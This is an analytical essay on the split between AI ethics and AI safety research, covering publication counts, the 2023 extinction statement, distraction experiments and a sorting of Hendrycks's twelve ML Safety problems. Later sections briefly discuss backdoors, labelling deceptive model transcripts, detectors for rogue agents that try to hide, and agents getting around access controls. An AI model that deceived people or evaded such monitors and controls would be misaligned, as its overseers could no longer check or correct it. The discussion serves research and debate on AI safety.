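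The two camps also seem to overlap. By Roytburg and Miller's own count, 51% of authors with two or more papers were mixed, meaning that their work contained keywords from both lists. Keywords are a crude guide to what people believe, but 51% is a large share.

Roytburg and Miller suggest two disagreements that may explain the gap. One is the complaint that work on existential risk takes talent, funding and attention away from people AI already harms. The other is engineers' complaint that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller don't try to settle either argument, and their data couldn't do so. Researchers who train in different departments and submit to different conferences would also form clusters, even if they never quarreled.

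In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what the AI ethics and AI safety communities study. Their ethics sample was the 1,770 papers published since 2018 at FAccT and AIES, two conferences on AI and society. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier survey and from the websites of 35 organizations and other researchers. The sources included CAIS and the NeurIPS ML Safety workshops, so the sample contains some of the program's own work. One of the two researchers then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk.

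Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one group's work. Ethics researchers wrote about software that manages workers, automated decisions that nobody can appeal, and data collected without consent. Safety researchers wrote about AI agents that collude, systems that improve themselves, and models whose stated reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer. But both groups worked on unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undocumented training data and malicious use. Both also studied what happens when the world changes after a model is trained, though safety researchers mostly asked whether the model becomes less accurate, while ethics researchers asked whether it becomes unfair to some groups.

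Over time the abstracts in the two collections grew more alike, mainly because the safety papers moved toward the ethics papers. This somewhat weakens the critics' case, since if fear of extinction had been pulling ethics researchers away from their subject, the ethics papers might have been expected to move instead. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound the same. Also, a researcher who left FAccT to write safety papers for NeurIPS would disappear from the ethics collection, and the remaining papers could be as focused on ethics as before even as their number fell.

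### Why a gap is weak evidence of a loss

Low co-authorship between two fields is weak evidence that one has grown at the other's expense, because it can be just as low when both are growing. Cardiologists and oncologists also write few papers together, but that doesn't show that cardiology has taken oncology's funding.

Displacement could even shrink the measured gap. Suppose a doctoral student publishes two papers on biased hiring software, then wins a safety fellowship and switches to studying backdoors. Critics worry about this kind of move, but in Roytburg and Miller's data she would be a mixed author, and her old and new collaborators would be two steps apart. If many students did the same, the two fields would appear to be reconciling.

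Roytburg and Miller have released their code and filtered papers, so somebody could look for such students by following repeat authors year by year and counting how many moved from ethics to safety and how many moved the other way. A large net flow toward safety, especially among people who had taken fellowships or prizes, would support the critics far better than any measure of clustering. Roughly equal flows would suggest ordinary changes of interest. People who left ethics without publishing on safety would need a separate search, because some of them may have gone to companies or given up research.

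### How large safety research has become

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), posted on the effective altruism movement's forum, covers the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onward. It used a language model to sort each paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The totals for safety follow, and those for 2026 cover only ICLR and ICML.

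| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

When Gebru complained in late 2022 that donors were steering AI research, about one in a hundred papers at the main conferences was about safety. By 2026 it was one in twelve. If safety research crowded out other work there, the effect should appear after 2023, not in the program's first two years.

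The three conferences accepted 7,251 more papers in 2025 than in 2022, and 696 of these, just under a tenth, were on safety. The number of papers on other topics more than doubled. The conferences kept accepting between 20% and 30% of submissions as they grew, so accepting a safety paper did not directly push out a fairness paper. Safety research could more plausibly have crowded out other work by competing for doctoral students, supervisors and reviewers, who have limited time.

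Most of the growth also doesn't come from the organizations the critics have in mind. The compilers searched the full texts for a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, including the big AI companies, and found a connection in about 600 of some 2,300 safety papers. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had one, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 they could retrieve did. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, ten times as many as any other philanthropic donor but only about 5% of the total. The compilers think they missed around a tenth of the connections, which wouldn't change the results much.

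Critics can reply that ML Safety could influence researchers without funding them. Hendrycks had set out to recruit researchers with no link to effective altruism, and these numbers are what we would expect if he had succeeded. We would also expect them if companies had begun selling chatbots and academics had followed their lead. The steepest rise came in 2024, after both the release of ChatGPT and the extinction statement, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the dates. The subjects of the papers slightly favor the commercial explanation. Interpretability was the largest group, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457, while scheming and deception had 34.

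Checking whether safety research crowded out fairness research also requires a comparable count of fairness papers. The compilers sorted papers into an ethics and fairness class but gave no count for it in their post. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, records that papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences rose from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024 and had risen every year since 2019. However, the index's "responsible AI" category also includes safety, security and privacy. The three conferences in the table above accepted 269 more safety papers in 2024 than in 2023, while the index's total rose by 286. The two counts use different methods, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but their closeness is a reason not to treat the index's rise as a rise in fairness research.

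Even a full series of counts wouldn't settle whether safety research crowded out fairness research. If fairness papers went from 200 in 2022 to 400 in 2025, they would have doubled, yet their share of the three conferences would have slipped from 4% to a little over 3%. A critic could call that crowding out, but the fairness papers could have lost share to work on general capabilities, which fills far more of the program than safety does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar imbalance among companies. Nearly all the leading developers publish their models' scores on tests of ability, while few publish results on tests of responsible AI, a category that includes both safety and fairness.

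Whether safety funding displaced other research also depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Without AI safety, Open Philanthropy would more likely have funded vaccine trials than FAccT research. The National Science Foundation, however, had already funded fairness research, and a program officer with a fixed budget might well have chosen between fairness and safety. Comparing the agency's fairness awards before and after its safety program began in 2023 would be a fair and fairly easy test of displacement.

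### The extinction statement

After May 30, 2023, critics most often accused CAIS of distracting people. That day, it released a one-sentence statement whose signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to CNN (2023), David Krueger, a Cambridge professor, first proposed the sentence. He had also co-written the agenda on "human existential safety" that Hendrycks and his colleagues cited in 2021. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

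Lazar and colleagues replied the same day that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should shut their data centers and the researchers should stop trying to make the systems safe. If the signatories thought the danger was some way off, as Lazar and colleagues suspected, then inequality, loss of freedom and other harms already under way deserved more weight. Lazar and colleagues also expected a person misusing AI to cause a disaster long before an AI caused one on its own, and feared that rules written for rogue machines would entrench the companies whose leaders had signed.

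Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warns that focusing on a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Writing from a bioethics perspective, Jecker (2024) complains that the "headline-grabbing nature" of existential risk takes attention from the fair distribution of AI's benefits and dangers.

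Hendrycks answered on Twitter that the statement did not stop anyone from dealing with other risks, such as algorithmic bias. "Societies can manage multiple risks at once; it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and,'" he wrote, in a post that CNN quoted. He added that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. The center's press release had also called it "crucial" to address harms people already feel. Hendrycks listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks there, which overlap only partly with the wrongful arrests and wage theft that Bender and Hanna wrote about.

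The reply that societies can manage several risks at once rebuts the claim that nobody can care about both. A country can keep a nuclear arms-control office and a public health service. The reply is weaker against a claim about scarcity, because a Senate committee has a limited number of hearing days and a minister's adviser can brief on only so many subjects in a week. Critics such as Cho were complaining about how people had used that time. The reply doesn't show that societies did manage several risks in 2023.

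Brauner and Chan (2023), two academics who had helped write the statement and collect signatures, gave a fuller answer that August in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They said distraction was the complaint they heard most often, and argued that present and future harms have common causes. One is that engineers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. For example, a program meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most used past spending as a measure of need, and it discriminated against Black patients because hospitals had spent less on them. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. They proposed remedies for both kinds of harm, including independent audits, public oversight of large computing facilities, and more public money for research outside the companies.

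The health care example is a good one because a stand-in measure went wrong, much as the boat-racing program's score did in the 2021 paper. A researcher who learned to catch such errors would help patients now and might help everyone later. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of shared problems also supports the argument. But it doesn't apply to harms that an operator intends, such as software designed to underpay workers, and Brauner and Chan concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

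They also had an answer to Lazar and colleagues' dilemma. Many researchers expected AI to surpass people within five to twenty years, and governments may need that long to build international institutions. So someone can think the danger is years away and still want to start now, as people do with climate change. By 2026 CAIS had also moved some way toward the other half of the dilemma by campaigning for an international slowdown.

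The philosopher Huw Price criticized a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Airline passengers accept about one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price thought the acceptable risk of human extinction should be lower still. He argued that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger with that much confidence.

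This is a convincing reason to keep some people working on extinction, but not any particular number, and the critics' complaint is largely about the number. Price acknowledges that time and money are limited, and thinks one community should therefore study near and distant risks together so that specialists don't duplicate effort. Hendrycks would have welcomed that advice in 2021, but following it would have required a list of problems that covered more of the harms operators cause on purpose.

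### Do headlines about extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

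Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. Reading headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The last column is the P value, adjusted for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

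| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
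| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the changes should be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, though the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

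This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which frightened readers forget about bias. The article's title is still a little stronger than its results, because participants can rate extinction higher without rating discrimination lower, while a foundation that spends money on one has less for the other. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks and to consider signing a petition on responsible AI, but their published test of distraction uses only the ratings. The rankings would be closer to the choice that funders face.

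By February 2024 the control group had seen almost a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, not that of the first wave of coverage in spring 2023. None of the participants took part as a conference organizer or grant officer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published in September, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review discusses them alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

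### Officials' attention

Governments certainly paid attention to the risk of extinction. Lazar and colleagues noted that, before the center's statement came out, the British prime minister's office had raised it and a White House document on AI strategy had mentioned it. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November, and several governments have since set up safety institutes. Roytburg and Miller complain that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 concentrates on technical control and neglects bias. They make the opposite complaint about UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, which are strong on fairness but don't deal with long-term catastrophe. So both communities have had official audiences, though not always the same ones.

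Rules about present harms still influence company practice. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, 60% of organizations said in 2025 that Europe's data protection law had shaped their responsible use of AI, a larger share than for any other rule or standard. That law predates this dispute, though, so its continued influence is weak evidence of what legislators might have passed if they had focused on something else in 2023.

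Transparency gives a slightly better test, because Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had asked regulators to concentrate on it. The average score on an index of how much AI developers disclose about their data, computing power and effects rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, when extinction was in the headlines, then fell to 40 in 2025. If talk of extinction had reduced the pressure on companies to disclose, the score should probably have fallen sooner. But three readings of one index are weak evidence, and companies may have had commercial reasons for both changes.

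Hearings would be a better place to look, since legislatures publish transcripts. A researcher could count how much time speakers spent on discrimination, surveillance, labor and extinction in every hearing on AI in Washington, London and Brussels from 2021 to 2025. If time on the first three fell after May 2023 while the total stayed about the same, that would support Cho's complaint that extinction was taking attention away from other issues. If the total grew and time on present harms grew with it, Hendrycks's "yes/and" would fairly describe what legislators did.

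## Does the motive change the value of the research?

The critics may be right that fear of extinction motivated the 2021 list of problems. Hendrycks's own newsletter comment makes that hard to deny, at least in his case. But a student choosing a thesis topic from the list can still ask why the motive should matter, as long as the methods work.

### Judging an idea by its origin

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study showed that her constituents wouldn't elect her otherwise. Her reason is unimpressive, but it has no bearing on whether the policy is right.

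The origin of a belief is sometimes evidence that it is true. If someone formed a belief by looking at a cat from a few feet away in daylight, the belief is probably true, because people see nearby things reliably in good light. It is much harder to use a belief's origin to show that it is false. A magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Learning that a belief came from an eight ball may show that the believer has no good grounds for it, but to show that the belief is false, a critic would need to trace it to a source that is wrong more often than right. So critics who trace the fear of AI to eugenics or to a few donors' money can at best show that people hold the fear on poor grounds. They can't show in this way that AI is safe, and few of them try to.

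But supporters of the program have used an argument from origin too. The extinction statement of May 2023 gave no reasons. It was persuasive because of who signed it, on the reasoning that people who know the technology probably have some basis for their fear. Klement points out that this kind of argument is open to the same kind of reply. Anyone who relies on the signatories' expertise has to accept questions about how they formed their opinion, including questions about their friends, funders and shareholdings.

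How much a claim's origin matters also depends on how good the other evidence is. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses scientists who explain religious belief as a by-product of the mind's habit of detecting agents. The post argues that this explanation would be irrelevant if we had incontrovertible evidence that God exists, but has some relevance because we don't.

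ML Safety contains some claims that can be tested and some that can't. For example, anyone can plant backdoors in a model and count how many a detector finds. But Hendrycks and his co-authors scored their twelve problems for importance by judging such things as whether progress on one would avert a more plausible permanent catastrophe than progress on another. Nobody can test those judgments, so it is fair to ask how they reached them.

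### Where values enter research

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* follows the sociologist Max Weber in separating four stages at which values can affect science: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting or rejecting an answer, and applying the result. Almost all philosophers agree that the interests of scientists, funders and society influence the choice of problem. They disagree about whether values do, or should, affect the two middle stages.

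If fear of extinction affected only the choice of problems, ML Safety did what every science does, but this defense is weaker than it sounds. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that most truths, such as the number of offside positions in a minor football league, aren't worth knowing. Scientists look for significant truths, and our values help decide which ones are significant. A critic can therefore accept every result the program has produced and still complain that it answered the wrong questions.

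Values can also enter later, when a scientist decides whether to accept a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that accepting one always carries some risk of error, so the scientist must decide how bad the error would be. Deciding whether to approve a drug, for example, means weighing possible deaths from its side effects against possible deaths from the untreated disease.

The same choice comes up whenever someone decides whether an alarm is good enough. Let *M* be how bad it is to miss a real hazard and *F* how bad it is to investigate a false one. A warning is worth investigating if the probability that it is real exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). An operator who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should investigate anything with more than a 10% chance of being real. An operator who thinks a miss is 999 times as bad should investigate anything above 0.1%. The second operator,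 who may be thinking of human extinction, could reject a detector that the first would install.

Researchers can largely avoid this difficulty by reporting how a detector performs at many thresholds and letting users choose one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey similarly proposed in 1956 that scientists supply evidence and probabilities and let others decide whether to accept a hypothesis.

Heather Douglas, another philosopher, found a harder case in experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous, so someone had to make a judgment before there were any numbers to report. Researchers who study deception in language models do something similar when they read a transcript and decide whether the model was lying or confused. A person who already fears deceptive AI may settle the doubtful cases differently from someone who thinks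 the fear is silly. A motive could affect results more easily here than in any of the program's other subjects. A team can guard against this by having people with opposite expectations label the same transcripts separately and publishing how often they disagreed.

None of this amounts to what philosophers call preference bias, in which researchers break their field's standards to get the result they want, as some did for tobacco companies. The program's best-known critics don't accuse it of that, and its researchers have published a result that reflects badly on several of Hendrycks's own benchmarks.

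### Sorting the twelve problems

One way to test how much the list depends on fear of extinction is to ask which of the twelve problems a funder would still fund if she gave extinction no weight. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this in an appendix table that matches each problem with the risks it would directly reduce. Three kinds of risk in the table are near-term. System risks threaten the reliability of a single machine-learning system, operational risks threaten an organization's ability to run one safely, and institutional risks threaten the ability of institutions and society to act in an informed and prudent way. The fourth kind covers the same three risks in the future.

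Each of the twelve problems has a tick for future risks and for at least one near-term kind of risk. Nine would reduce system risks, eight operational risks and five institutional risks. But a tick doesn't show how large the reduction would be or whether it would be worth the money. The last column below gives a judgment on that for the imaginary funder, based mostly on the paper's own examples.

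| Problem | Near-term risks ticked | Would she still pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, extreme events | System, operational | Yes. Cars already meet strange stop signs. |
| Deliberate attacks | System | Yes. Malware writers already try to fool detectors. |
| Anomaly detection | System, operational | Yes. Operators need warning of inputs a system can't handle. |
| Calibrated, honest outputs | System, operational | Yes. A doctor has to know when to overrule a model. |
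| Hidden functions and backdoors | System, operational | Yes. One poisoned model can spread to many products. |
| Proxy gaming | System | Yes. Platforms already chase clicks at their users' expense. |
| Cybersecurity | All three | Yes. Attackers already threaten power grids. |
| Value learning | Operational, institutional | In part, for feeds that serve users' wellbeing. |
| Translating values into action | System | In part, for better-behaved chatbots. |
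| Unintended consequences | All three | In part, for feedback loops in recommendations. |
| Informed decision-making | Operational, institutional | In part, for ordinary forecasting. |
| Value clarification | Institutional | Hardly. |

Seven of the twelve problems would keep her support even without the extinction argument, and four more would keep some of it. Another judge might classify a problem or two differently, but it is hard to see how most of the list could lose her support. This supports Hendrycks's claim that people with very different fears could share a research program. The ticks are a poor guide, since unintended consequences has all three even though much of that research aims to stop systems from developing goals such as self-preservation.

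### A detector that both funders want

The imaginary funder and someone who fears extinction would both pay for all the anomaly detection research that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed. A hospital that uses a model to read X-rays wants a warning when the scanner is faulty or the patient has an implant unlike any in the training data. The methods available in 2021 were poor. Detectors for large images couldn't reliably flag random noise, even though it looked like nothing in their training data. The proposed research also included detectors that could trace where an anomaly came from and separate a nuisance from a real hazard.

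They would start to disagree over which tests to run. In his 2022 post for effective altruists, Hendrycks and a co-author described the long-term goal as an "AI watchdog" that catches rogue AI agents well before they do serious damage. Because a rogue agent, unlike a faulty scanner, would try to hide, the person who fears extinction wants tests in which an opponent tries to slip past the detector. The post describes this kind of research as more neglected. Present-day uses still give some reason to fund it, because a bank's fraud investigators also face people who are trying not to be noticed.

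The post lists objections to each line of research, without endorsing them all. One objection to anomaly detection is that "by the time something is going wrong, we are already dead", which would make little sense to the hospital. Another, which gets one sentence, is that better detectors make totalitarian government more feasible. A program that notices unusual behavior can pick out a new pathogen or a dissident. An AI ethics researcher might agree that the problem deserves funding and still want much of the money spent on reducing that danger, for example by building detectors that can't identify individuals.

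### Problems that lean on the long term

Value clarification is the clearest case on the other side. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped researchers would eventually build systems that "philosophize at an expert level", but in 2022 the post listed "Nothing" under what researchers were doing about this. They suggested starting with the philosophy olympiad, a competition for school students, or with models that predict how influential a philosophy paper will be. Later systems might work out what people would endorse after long deliberation.

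The paper's near-term examples include the fair sharing of vaccines. A funder worried about vaccines would pay doctors, ethicists and health ministries, and would want to hear from countries that had received too few doses. She would have no reason to think that a lack of AI systems that do philosophy had caused the shortage.

The proposal makes much more sense to someone who expects humanity's values to become permanent soon. Some longtermists hope for a "long reflection", a period for settling the great moral questions before doing anything irreversible. If powerful AI arrives first, the values people happen to hold at the time may last, so better moral arguments would be needed soon. Hendrycks and his co-author mention the objection that this danger is overrated, and anyone who accepts it loses most of the reason to fund the research. They would still have a better present-day argument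 than the paper gave, which is that people now ask chatbots for moral advice and the quality of the answers matters to them.

Power-averseness, which Hendrycks added to the list for effective altruists, has changed even more. One idea was to have other models estimate how much power an agent needed before it began a task, then penalize the agent for taking more. According to the post, such agents would be somewhat less capable. In 2022 it was hard to see who would pay for this except people who feared an AI takeover.

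Companies have since given AI agents access to email, code and payments, and none of them wants an agent that collects permissions it doesn't need. Security engineers have long applied the same rule, called least privilege, to employees and ordinary software. A problem that looked remote has become practical in about four years, to the credit of a program that set out to choose problems likely to get worse. But a company can usually enforce least privilege with passwords and access controls. Research on making an agent *averse* to power still depends on the fear that the agent could get around those controls.

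### What the list leaves out

Critics have a stronger argument when they ask what the funder who ignores extinction would put on her own list of problems. It would include discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers, which the twelve problems touch on at most indirectly.

The categories of risk in the appendix help to explain why. Each near-term kind is a risk to the ability of a system, an organization or an institution to function. A warehouse might use software to set a pace so fast that its workers skip their breaks. The software is reliable, the managers know how to run it, and the company makes good decisions by its own standards. The harm to the workers fits none of the categories, unless somebody argues that it weakens society as a whole. The scheme has military origins, and it suits a commander who wants to know what might stop a mission from succeeding much better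 than it suits the people on the receiving end.

Sociologists call research that falls through such gaps "undone science". *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* defines this as research that remains unfunded, unfinished or ignored although social movements or civil society groups think it worth doing. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* gives the example of rare diseases, which medical and pharmaceutical researchers long neglected until patients' associations drew attention to them. AI ethics researchers can see themselves in the patients' position.

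The comparison is imperfect, because many researchers were studying discrimination in 2021 and had their own conference, so its absence from one list doesn't mean science neglected it. Hendrycks could also say the term applies to his own work, since hardly anyone was working on power-averseness, and a nonprofit that campaigns for neglected research is the kind of group the definition describes. The list's omissions matter mainly if the field comes to define safety by the list.

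In his own summary, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published on May 28, 2023, Hendrycks called the list "far from comprehensive" and said the aim was to highlight problems that might be under-emphasized. His center released the extinction statement two days later, but the summary doesn't mention extinction. An institute devoted to AI ethics evidently thought its readers could use the research without that argument. Its decision to publish the summary is a small example of the coalition Hendrycks wanted, though not an endorsement.

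### What should count as AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose to close the gap by changing what people mean by "safety". On their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on biased hiring software would then be safety research in the same sense as research on rogue agents.

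Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but talk and act as though it were false. For example, they treat safety as wholly or mainly about future catastrophes. As evidence, Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite websites, introductory guides and the 2021 definition of ML Safety, which mentions "long-term and long-tail risks". They are too quick to read "long-tail" as roughly a synonym for "catastrophic", because the paper's leading example of a long-tail event is an odd stop sign. The importance scores in the appendix, which count only the risk of catastrophes, would have been better evidence for the same conclusion.

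Another departure is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes philosophical arguments about why machines might seek power and many proposals for regulation. Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, call governance essential. They limited their proposals to experimental machine learning because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that narrow definitions of AI safety make everyone less safe. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its developers trained it on text containing both. Researchers who put the two problems in separate fields may miss a remedy for both.

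They also describe a kind of gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run nearly the same experiment on a present-day model, and only one adds that the lesson will carry over to more powerful systems. If safety means preventing future catastrophes, only that team has done safety research, though its experiment is no better. Researchers who already believe in the danger are more likely to add such a claim. The 2022 workshop's prizes for explaining a paper's relevance to existential risk rewarded this kind of claim.

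Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the same conferences and journals to publish both ethics and safety research, AI companies to combine their ethics and safety teams, and safety funders to support work that never mentions catastrophe. The last change would cost little and would remove the temptation to add a sentence about catastrophe.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to rank projects by how much harm they would prevent. They suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank first, but they don't calculate it, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will still rank extinction first. A broader definition would make that person argue for the ranking instead of relying on the definition, but it would not settle what to study first.

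It also wouldn't bring in everything AI ethics researchers care about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that questions about who may legitimately hold power over others don't fit naturally into talk of harm reduction, and that accountability is mainly about justice for people a system has already harmed. A woman contesting a computer's refusal of her loan may be asking for an explanation she is owed, whether or not it makes later decisions safer.

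### What would still divide the two camps

The imaginary funder differs from a longtermist only in her opinion about extinction. Bristow and colleagues think disagreement about extinction causes much of the quarrel, but they also find a difference in values that doesn't depend on it. People in AI safety mostly want to protect the greatest number, including future generations, while people in AI ethics give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

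An AI ethics researcher could come to believe that AI poses a serious risk of extinction and still insist on funding for work on biased policing software. A safety researcher could stop believing in that risk and still put preventing rare failures that would hurt millions, such as a collapse of the power grid, ahead of preventing discrimination against a small minority. If so, a good forecast of the danger would narrow the dispute over the list but not end it.

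The camps also agree on more than their arguments suggest. Bristow and colleagues report that both blame much of the trouble on competition and weak accountability, doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, and support many of the same rules. Both also seem to fear that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo, which is the program's reason for starting early.

Bristow and colleagues observe that a line of research can have objectionable origins and still develop in valuable directions, or the reverse. They want researchers to work out which parts of the safety agenda its founders' ideology has affected. Sorting the agenda's research problems one at a time is a start on that.

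The critics add that even if everyone's motives are pure, talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, which helps the company recruit staff, attract investors and steer regulators toward distant dangers. Some AI ethics researchers would cooperate more readily if people in AI safety admitted this, whether or not the danger is real.
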